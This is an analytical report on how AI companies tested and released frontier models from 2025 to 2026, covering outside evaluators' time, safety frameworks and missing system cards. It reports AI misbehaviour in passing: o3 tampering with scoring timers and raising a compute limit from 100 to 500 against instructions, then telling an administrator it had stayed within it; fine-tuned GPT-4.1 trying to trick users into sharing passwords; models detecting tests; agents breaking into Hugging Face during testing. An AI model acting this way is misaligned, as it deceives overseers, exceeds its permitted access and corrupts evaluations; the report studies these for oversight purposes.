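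The system card for o3 and o4-mini addresses some of the testers' complaints. OpenAI wrote that it had run tests throughout training and on several checkpoints, then ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it meant to launch.

OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions of the models, which it had trained not to refuse requests. They scored above 20 per cent in each of the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The launch versions refused every request for operational planning. Testing helpful-only versions is useful for finding out what a model already knows, but it doesn't replace the tests that OpenAI's critics said were missing. Those would involve fine-tuning the model on specialist biology to show what someone with expertise and good data could turn it into. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that more fine-tuning or longer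 tests might reveal abilities it had not seen.

Before the launch, OpenAI found that o3 gave false answers 33 per cent of the time in a test that asked questions about people, about twice o1's rate of 16 per cent. OpenAI published both figures and said it needed to do more research on the cause. Hasan Can, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, speculated that OpenAI had rushed o3 out in response to Gemini 2.5 Pro before it was fully ready. He may be right about the hurry, but OpenAI already knew about this fault, so it would have needed more time to fix the model rather than to test it.

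### How long outside testers had with o3

METR is the only outside tester for which OpenAI published the length of testing. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that METR's work on earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini "spanned 15 days". According to thezvi, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes METR's report at length, METR had three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, or if METR had access for three weeks and spent 15 days on the evaluation.

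Both figures are well above the "less than a week" that some testers reported to the Financial Times. Those testers may have been counting only their days with a nearly finished model. OpenAI wrote that outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, but it didn't give the date they received the final versions, which would settle much of the dispute.

| Outside tester | Published time with o3 | What it examined |
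|---|---|---|
| METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (thezvi) | Carrying out long tasks without help |
| Apollo Research | None in the system card | Deception and scheming |
| Pattern Labs | None in the system card | Hacking |
| US AI Safety Institute | None in the system card | Hacking and biology |
| UK AI Security Institute | None in the system card | Hacking, chemical and biological risks, autonomy |

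METR called the time "relatively short". It gave o3 only simple software for running commands and did no elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. When METR tested o1, three engineer-weeks of elicitation had more than doubled an early version of its main measurement. The same work would have taken one engineer the whole o3 testing window, but three engineers could have done it in a week, so METR was short of staff time as much as calendar time.

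The main measurement is a "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put it at about an hour and a half for o3. If elicitation had helped o3 as much as it helped o1, the figure would have been more than three hours, so METR's result is better read as a minimum.

A short testing window can also make a model look more capable than it is, because testers need time to read what the model did as well as to run the test. METR found that o3 sometimes cheated. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer. METR counted such attempts as failures. If METR had missed the seven cases of cheating it found among 164 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, o3 would have appeared to perform far better than human experts.

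More time would not have solved METR's other problems. METR could not see o3's internal reasoning, which might have shown whether the model was underperforming on purpose. It also did not know how capable OpenAI had expected o3 to be, so it could not tell if a result was suspiciously low. OpenAI had shared some of its own test results, but METR said it had limited access to information it needed. A company could make the same decisions about what to disclose even if it had no competitors.

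METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. It said testing a finished model can give only limited assurance that it is safe, and suggested also testing models during development. A rule that just lengthened the final testing period would therefore meet only part of what METR asked for.

Much less is known about Apollo Research's access. OpenAI summarised Apollo's findings in the system card but didn't say how many days Apollo had and, as thezvi noted, didn't link to a full report. Apollo gave the models a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it. In one test, o3 had 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. Apollo found that o3 schemed less than o1 and considered catastrophic harm from scheming unlikely. Readers can't tell how much weight to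 give those conclusions without knowing how long Apollo worked or what it could not try.

### The Preparedness Framework clause on rivals

OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, the day before it released o3. It added a clause about competitors. If "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. The company said it would first do the following:

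- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably compared with the other developer's.

The clause applies to domestic and foreign developers alike, so a reckless release by xAI would count as much as one by DeepSeek. If OpenAI had thought that only Chinese competition justified lower requirements, it could have limited the exception to foreign companies, although it may have chosen neutral wording for simplicity.

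In practice, the clause may apply most easily to downloadable models, whoever makes them, because users can often remove the safeguards. Outsiders can also check these models more easily. METR evaluated R1 without DeepSeek's involvement and published the result on 5 March 2025, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*. OpenAI would find it harder to confirm what a rival's closed model could do and how well its safeguards worked.

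A sensible argument for the exception is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, OpenAI protects few people by withholding the same help, and it loses customers who had no bad intentions. But if every developer adopted the same rule, one careless release would allow all the others to lower their requirements until they were only slightly stricter than the careless developer's. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the condition.

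The clause covers the safeguards a model needs, not how long it must be tested, so it doesn't explain the short tests of o3. OpenAI had also concluded that o3 was below the "High" threshold at which the framework requires those safeguards, so it had no required safeguards to relax. The clause does weaken a claim OpenAI made about GPT-4o in 2024, that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. Under the clause, a competitor's release could change those processes.

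The update also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) mentions this change in its headline. OpenAI had disputed a higher persuasion risk score for GPT-4o after the model's launch. Under the updated framework, a similar score would no longer count towards the decision on a release.

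thezvi was uneasy that OpenAI had published new rules and then almost immediately released a model under them. A company could alter its framework just before a launch to avoid having to stop it. Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI hadn't done this with o3, but pointed out that he would not know if it had.

### GPT-4.1 without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, two days before o3, and published no system card for it. The company said the model was not "cutting edge" and so didn't need one, according to Architecture & Governance. This is consistent with the promise OpenAI made the next day, which covered only "frontier" models. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier, and outsiders can't easily check this without the kind of information a system card would contain.

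Architecture & Governance also says the Financial Times's insiders claimed that OpenAI had barely evaluated GPT-4.1. That attribution is doubtful, because the newspaper's report came out three days before the model did, and The Decoder's summary mentions o3 but not GPT-4.1. The lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 isn't evidence that OpenAI barely evaluated it, either.

GPT-4.1 could have new faults even if it was no more capable than the models OpenAI already sold. The researcher Owain Evans reported, in a post that thezvi reproduces, that GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers more often than GPT-4o after his team fine-tuned both on insecure code. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 sometimes tried to trick users into sharing a password. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the problem, so ordinary customers were unlikely to encounter it. But a safety report would still have been useful to businesses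 that planned to fine-tune the model.

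## Late and missing safety reports at Google and xAI in 2025

GPT-4.1 was one of several prominent models that American companies released in 2025 without a safety report. Google took 22 days to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July without one. Critics attributed Google's delay to a race between companies, but mostly blamed xAI itself for Grok 4's missing report. In that year's coverage of the two releases, nobody inside either company complained of a shortened testing window or named a rival as the cause.

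### The reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, it claimed that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google published the model's safety information in stages over the next three months.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
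| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a six-page model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document on specific safety tests |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | British lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its promises |

The complaints began in the week of the release. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". It also cited a Wired article from that week, which reported that Google had rushed product tests to ship sooner and that several reviewers had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns. Wired also reported that Google's trust and safety teams had added new roles after the complaints. The reviewers are the closest thing to insider witnesses in this episode, but they were talking about "various launches", and Transformer's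 summary doesn't connect them with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When the model card was published, it matched the order of events Google had given Fortune. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company ran a range of tests before the release, including attacks by specialist teams, and that its internal Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed some of the results and decided on the release.

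The safety figures in the card came from automated tests of Google's ordinary content rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke these rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 3.6 percentage points in text conversations and 4.2 points when users supplied an image. Google covers dangerous abilities in a separate set of rules, the Frontier Safety Framework. In the card, Google lists tests under this framework but gives no results, and promises a report on dangerous abilities "soon". The card does include a full page of scores comparing the model's performance with its competitors'.

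Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card "meager". He thought the missing results suggested that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and still hadn't finished them three weeks later (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He also allowed that Google might have completed the tests but now held back the results until a model was available to all its users.

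Google's statements fit the second explanation better. The company said in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after making the 2.5 series generally available. This looks like a publication policy, which would make the report late however long the testers had. The policy doesn't rule out unfinished tests, though. The 17-page document appeared 12 days after the card, and Google could have spent those days running tests or editing a report on tests it had run in March. It has not published the tests' start and end dates.

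Google held back important results. According to TIME, the April document concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) confirmed that the model had not reached any of the framework's critical levels, but the model's gains in hacking were large enough for Google to start a response plan, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. In tests of AI research skills, the model did worse than human experts on average, but its best attempts at two tasks beat the best expert solutions.

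These findings are mostly reassuring and give no sign that Google released a model its own rules should have stopped. But people who defend computer networks waited more than a month to read that a widely available model had become much better at hacking. OpenAI had also made readers wait for its safety findings on deep research that February.

### "Experimental" and "preview"

Google said the report was missing because the model was not a full release. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests, TIME reported. She said the purpose of such releases was to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that Google would publish the model card when it launched the production version.

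This is a reasonable way to develop software, and a report on a model that is about to change may soon be out of date. But the release was not very limited. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. It said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

By mid-April Google was calling the model a "preview". Kahn and Nolan wrote that people could use it, with some limits, through two Google services, and that Google was also making it widely available to American college students. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

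Google had labeled products experimental before. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety documents, Gemini 2.0 Pro was released only as an experimental model. Bard had also been called an "experiment", and Jen Gennai had said this was why her reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether it should go ahead. In 2025, the label instead let Google postpone the safety report. In both cases, ordinary people used the product as they would a finished one.

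### The letter from British lawmakers

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. TIME reported 60 signatories from several parties, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The group's website now lists 63, including members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

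The lawmakers wrote that Google had failed to honour the commitments it made in Seoul, and that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
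- state for each release which government agencies and independent testers were involved, and exactly when they did their tests.

The last request could reveal the most about rushed testing, because the dates when outsiders received a model and finished testing it would show how long they had. A safety report can describe every test in detail without including that information.

Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies and had picked Google because DeepMind's headquarters were nearby in London. The letter is therefore not evidence that Google behaved worse than its competitors. Kahn and Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and that safety experts criticised it too.

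### When the UK AI Security Institute received the model

Google had let the British institute evaluate earlier Gemini models. Fortune asked Google in April whether it had done so again, but the company did not answer. Its document of 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them.

In August a Google spokesperson said that the company's models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the model's release on 25 March. Fortune's article on the letter, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), quoted the spokesperson's statement but did not mention when the institute received the model, so readers could easily have wrongly concluded that the institute tested it before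 release.

Google's two statements are compatible if the March release was only an experiment, because the institute would then have received the model during development and could have influenced the final version. But if deployment means public access, as the lawmakers argued, the institute had no chance to influence the decision to deploy the model. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google can argue that it kept them.

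Google told TIME that it had also shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME doesn't report when they received it. If all the outside testers started after 25 March, Google saved several weeks by not waiting for them. Google has not said why the institute got the model late. Competition is one possible reason, but Google and the institute may have had trouble agreeing on terms of access.

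### Who blamed competition for Google's delay

In Fortune's article of 9 April, the reporters and experts outside the company offered the competitive explanation. Nolan and Kahn wrote that political changes and growing rivalry between large technology companies "may be" causing some of them to retreat from their safety commitments. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that pressure to be first, best and dominant had become more common. Bankston also spoke of a rush between companies, which he called "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" a week later.

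Wachter and Bankston, who study how companies and governments handle technology, didn't claim to know how Google had chosen 25 March, and neither named a competitor that Google was trying to beat. Bankston argued from the missing report that if companies could not keep even their most basic promises, they were "clearly releasing models too quickly". But a company could also publish a report late because its lawyers were cautious or because it did not want to reveal too much to competitors.

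The article's political explanation is at least as specific as the one based on rivalry. Nolan and Kahn pointed out that the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and that Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that policies for growth should come before safety. Google would have had less to fear from breaking a promise to the Biden administration once it was gone. This could explain a late report better than rivalry, because publishing a finished report on launch day takes a company almost no time.

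Among the British lawmakers, Browne described a race as a possible result of Google's behaviour, not its cause. He warned of "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI" if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, thought the problem was Google's priorities, and asked TIME how much of the company's investment went into public safety and how much into computing power.

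### What Google's leaders said about speed

Google's leaders gave no reason for the missing report, but they were open about wanting to move faster. In late February 2025, about four weeks before the release, co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a memo to employees working on Gemini that "competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot" (9to5Google, *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*). He thought Google could win if it "turbocharged" its efforts. He recommended coming into the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity (Fortune, 2025).

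The full memo, published in The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*, does not mention any rival or country. Brin wrote it five weeks after DeepSeek released R1, so he may have had the Chinese company in mind. But American companies were at least as active. According to The Verge, Anthropic released its first "hybrid reasoning" model and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that same week, while DeepSeek was still working on its next model.

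Brin complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", apparently meaning that they too often refused or dodged requests. He wanted Google to trust its users and stop building "nanny products". The Verge's reporter thought he seemed to be pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails. His complaint was the closest he came to telling anyone to shorten safety tests. But removing guardrails doesn't require less testing, since a company can spend months testing a model it has designed to refuse very little.

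Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless echoes the complaint. It lists the model's main safety limitations as refusing too much and sounding "preachy" when it refuses, and reports that Google had improved the tone of refusals. Both documents may reflect a concern that was already common at Google, since four weeks is a short time for a memo to change a model. Brin also had no formal role at the time apart from his board seat, although as a founder he could influence employees without one.

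Sundar Pichai's remarks at Google's developer conference that May relate more directly to the release. He said that in earlier years Google would have saved its best models for the conference, but now it was "just as likely to ship our most intelligent model on a Tuesday in March". Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out on a Tuesday in March. He added, "we're shipping faster than ever", according to the edited transcript in *Google I/O 2025* (Pichai, 2025), and a diagram in the presentation was titled "Shipping at a relentless pace".

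If Google had followed its older habit and held the model for the conference in May, it could have published both the model card and the 17-page document before anyone outside the company could use the model. The institute in London might also have received the model before the release. Pichai's remarks are therefore good evidence that Google's wish for speed contributed to the delay in its safety reporting, even if the testers had enough time. He said the reason was to get the best models to users quickly, and he did not mention a competitor in the published passage.

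Google's leaders remained proud of how quickly the company released products. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis in February 2026 described a return to the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier, with "calculated risks" and quick releases, but also stressed being thoughtful and rigorous about what Google ships. In May, Pichai (2026) described the past year as one of "relentless shipping" in *I/O 2026*.

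The model card gives a better idea of which competitors Google was watching. It compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with two models from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. On every benchmark where Google listed a score for DeepSeek's R1, at least one of the competing American models did better. This doesn't prove a motive, but if Google hurried to stay ahead of the best competing model, that model was American.

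### xAI's draft framework

xAI had made fewer promises than Google, but the Seoul commitments applied to it too. By the summer of 2025 it had published only a draft of its safety framework and had missed its deadline for the final version.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) shows that a company's safety framework can reveal little about its testing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked outside experts to grade seven companies. xAI and Google DeepMind both received a D+ for their safety frameworks, although xAI's was still a draft. For risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies carry out, Google DeepMind received a C− and xAI an F. According to the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could contribute to disasters such as biological terrorism.

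The panel finished scoring in early July, before xAI released Grok 4, so the controversy over that model did not affect the grades. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tested thoroughly but kept the results secret could still score badly.

### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed or would come out later, and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied on X that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no results.

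Hendrycks's reply left xAI in roughly the position Google was in before 16 April, because outsiders could not check the claim that tests had taken place. Google, however, had promised a report. xAI later published a model card for Grok 4, though on 29 August TIME still described the model as having no safety report. Readers can learn from a late card what a company tested, but not necessarily whether the company knew the results when it released the model.

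Shortly before Grok 4 launched, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. Users soon found problems in Grok 4 too, and xAI acknowledged two similar faults. When asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI said it had investigated immediately, changed the model's instructions and published the details.

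More testing might have caught the model's habit of consulting Musk's views, since anyone who asked it about a controversial subject might have noticed. The surname problem depended on a meme that had gone viral shortly before, so testers working a month earlier could not have seen it. Neither fault is much evidence about the tests Hendrycks mentioned, which look for abilities such as helping to make weapons.

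### Criticism from OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known criticism of Grok 4 came from researchers at two of xAI's competitors. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He complained that there was no system card or information about tests for dangerous abilities. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible* that Barak also said Grok offered advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

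Barak said he had not wanted to post about Grok because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". He was talking about his own motives for the criticism, and in the quoted posts he didn't discuss why xAI had released the model without a report.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices. He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had "issues" too, but said they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented what they found. "xAI does not," he wrote. This claim went further than his evidence, because he could see that xAI had published nothing but not whether it had tested the model, and Hendrycks said that it had.

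Barak and Marks had something to gain, since customers who distrust xAI may turn to OpenAI or Anthropic. But anyone could verify their main point, that there was no system card. Al-Sibai reports that an anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tested Grok 4 independently and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". The anonymous test is weak evidence by itself, but it supports Barak's complaint about dangerous advice.

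Their employers' interests may also have influenced what they left out. Someone at OpenAI or Anthropic who blamed competition for xAI's haste would be partly blaming their own company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this pressure in an interview with Wired that spring. He said that if competitors released more capable models while Anthropic waited, "We're just going to lose and stop existing as a company," as Transformer quoted him.

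### Was any rival blamed for Grok 4?

Nobody in Nolan's or Al-Sibai's article blames a competitor for the missing system card. Barak and Marks criticised xAI's conduct. Nolan emphasised its owner, Musk, and contrasted the release with his warnings since 2014 that AI threatens humanity's existence. The contrast makes Musk look hypocritical, but it doesn't explain why xAI published no system card. Musk may have thought the reports achieve little, or nobody may have been assigned to write one.

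Barak's criticism included the Chinese company DeepSeek as a better example, listing it with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that customarily publish safety documents for their models. He also joked that even DeepSeek's R1 at least sometimes needed a "jailbreak", a trick to get around a model's safeguards, before it would give harmful answers. His comparison was generous to DeepSeek, since the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it an F for sharing information and gave xAI a C+ before Grok 4. The institute cautioned that such voluntary reporting is less common in Chinese corporate culture.

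Competition may still have played a part. The Future of Life Institute wrote that "competitive pressures and technological ambition" were far ahead of safety work across the industry, and xAI was selling its chatbot in the same market as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But those three companies faced pressure too, and all had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models, so rivalry alone can't explain why xAI published nothing for Grok 4 in July. Its managers' choices must account for much of the difference, unless a company trying to catch up feels more pressure than the leaders do. Only people inside xAI could say which explanation is right, and their accounts of the company's culture did not come out until 2026.

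## Launch pressure and testing time from December 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI was hurrying to answer a Google model, three years after Google declared a code red over ChatGPT. Over the following year, outside testers complained of having less time than before, and Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on its lead over competitors. But OpenAI and Anthropic held back models and postponed training in 2026 while close competitors kept releasing theirs, so competition evidently left them some choice.

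### Altman's code red

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025 and added it to its search engine and other products the same day. The model did well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. Google's chatbot was also gaining users. It had 650 million monthly users in October, although ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

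On 1 December Altman told employees in a memo, first reported by The Information, that he was declaring a code red because it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Altman wanted a "surge" to improve the chatbot (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). Work on advertising and autonomous agents would have to wait. He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

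None of this is evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests. The accounts of Altman's memo describe delays to other products, whereas Google moved some of its trust and safety staff to product work in 2022. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before to make employees drop lower-priority tasks and focus on a single goal. Safety testing would suffer if managers considered it a lower priority, but it could gain staff if they saw it as part of improving ChatGPT.

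Google was the main competitor in these accounts, though Goldman also mentioned Anthropic and Meta. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, also used the term "code red" about Anthropic. She wrote in internal messages that OpenAI had to catch up in areas where competitors such as Anthropic dominated, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*.

*Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* reports that a month before the memo, Axios asked top AI executives which American rival they feared most, and all of them named Google. The question left out Chinese companies, so the answers can't show whether the executives feared Google more than DeepSeek.

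Goldman wrote that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and had to keep increasing its subscription revenue to satisfy investors. A popular Google chatbot threatened both plans. The source who described o1's 2024 release had also linked the need for money to the need to look better than rivals.

### The launch date of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Tom Warren of The Verge had reported that OpenAI had planned to launch it later in December, but that "pressure from competitors has moved the release forward" to 9 December (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, 2025).

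According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), OpenAI's executives denied that Gemini 3 had prompted the release, saying the company develops several models at once and had worked on this one for "many months". Simo said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025).

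Simo was probably right that OpenAI hadn't built the model because of Gemini 3. Selected business customers, including Shopify, Zoom and the legal startup Harvey, had been trying it for "several weeks", so, as Kahn pointed out, OpenAI must have completed it before the code red. But a company can spend many months on a model and still choose its launch date because of a competitor. Gemini 3 came out about two weeks before Altman's code red memo, so OpenAI could already have moved the date in response to Google.

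The memo is better evidence of a connection with Google than Warren's unnamed source. According to Goldman, Altman promised employees a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. Whatever his colleagues later told the press, he presented the model to his staff as an answer to Google.

If Warren was right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by three weeks at most, because the original date was also in December. Nobody in these reports says how many of those days would have gone to safety testing. Business customers had the model for weeks, but they were checking whether it was useful for legal work or software, not whether it could help someone build a weapon. Their access suggests a nearly finished version existed in November, which safety testers could also have used. Simo said OpenAI released models only when it was confident that "the safety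 protocols have been followed".

TechCrunch wrote in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* that some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.2 so that it would have more time "to improve it". This sounds like a request for a better product, though an engineer might count fewer dangerous answers as an improvement. TechCrunch doesn't mention safety tests and was repeating a claim from elsewhere. For GPT-4o, by contrast, Fortune's source said that safety teams had pleaded for more time. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that OpenAI hurried the launch of GPT-5.2 because of Google, but not that it shortened safety testing.

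### What outside testers said in July 2026

Complaints about testing time returned in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Some outside testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The testers are anonymous, and the article doesn't link the figure to any company or model. This is weaker evidence than the Financial Times' 2025 account of o3's tests, which drew on eight sources and concerned a particular release.

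The testers and researchers who spoke to Axios described several obstacles:

- **Computing costs.** Larger tests use more computing power, and some have become too expensive to build and run.
- **Limited access.** Testers often share a single connection to a model and soon reach the cap on how many requests they can send.
- **Models that cheat.** Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is testing them.
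- **Tests that are too easy.** Amin Karbasi, a chief AI scientist at Cisco, said there was "a crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95 per cent, the companies may be training their models on the test.

Because of these problems, testers learn less in the same number of days. A tester who reaches the request limit every morning may complete fewer runs in two weeks than a tester without a limit could in three days. Testers who suspect cheating also have to read what a model did instead of relying on its score, as METR did with o3.

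Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, gave an example of the expense. His company had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To do this responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told him its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would save money, but the model would be looking for weaknesses in other people's systems, which is alarming after the Hugging Face incident.

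Chan thought the short windows, limited access and high costs all came from testers' dependence on the companies. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," he said. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." This dependence explains why testers can't insist on another week, but not why companies gave them less time, since a company that gives access voluntarily could also choose to give more time.

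The Axios reporter's explanation was that American AI companies "race to get new models to market". None of the people quoted blamed a particular competitor, American or Chinese. The article mentions Russia and North Korea only as buyers of software flaws.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, questioned whether the days just before a release were still the most important. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because it happened during a test before a release. More testing days wouldn't have prevented it, and might have made such an accident more likely if the test environment was badly isolated. Some testers therefore want access while a model is still in training.

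### Anthropic's competitor condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of rules for handling severe risks, much like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The policy had included a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month.

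Anthropic's old promise was to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new condition, it can continue with inadequate safeguards if a competitor is close behind, even if that competitor has done nothing dangerous. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 was narrower in this respect, because it applied only after another developer's risky release.

The usual argument for such a condition is that a company that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Fudan University describes this reasoning in its summary of a report on pauses, which proposed that leading companies in several countries stop together and verify that the others have stopped. Amodei made a similar point to Wired in 2025.

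Every company in a close race can use this argument, which weakens it. If three developers with the same rule are within weeks of one another, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however poor its safeguards. The promise is therefore least likely to apply when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

The condition covers competitors in any country, but American ones would trigger it more often. In November 2026 Amodei said that the American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, while their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic regarded six months as a significant lead, it could usually pause without worrying about a Chinese company, but OpenAI or Google might be too close. A law that made all three wait would remove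 much of the reason for the exception.

In *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, Voss (2026) attributes Anthropic's change to "competitive pressure" but names no competitor in the article's main points. Voss also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic around the same time because the company refused to let it use the technology for autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. Voss doesn't claim that losing government business led to the new policy, though it could have made Anthropic more anxious about its position.

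Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. They graded the companies mostly on public documents, and several of them have long campaigned or warned about AI risks.

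### Models and training that OpenAI held back

OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because of a federal government request, not because of competitors. Altman told staff that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, The Information reported. The government would approve customers one by one. Altman said this was the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible. In April, OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, had also limited the release of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, to selected partners.

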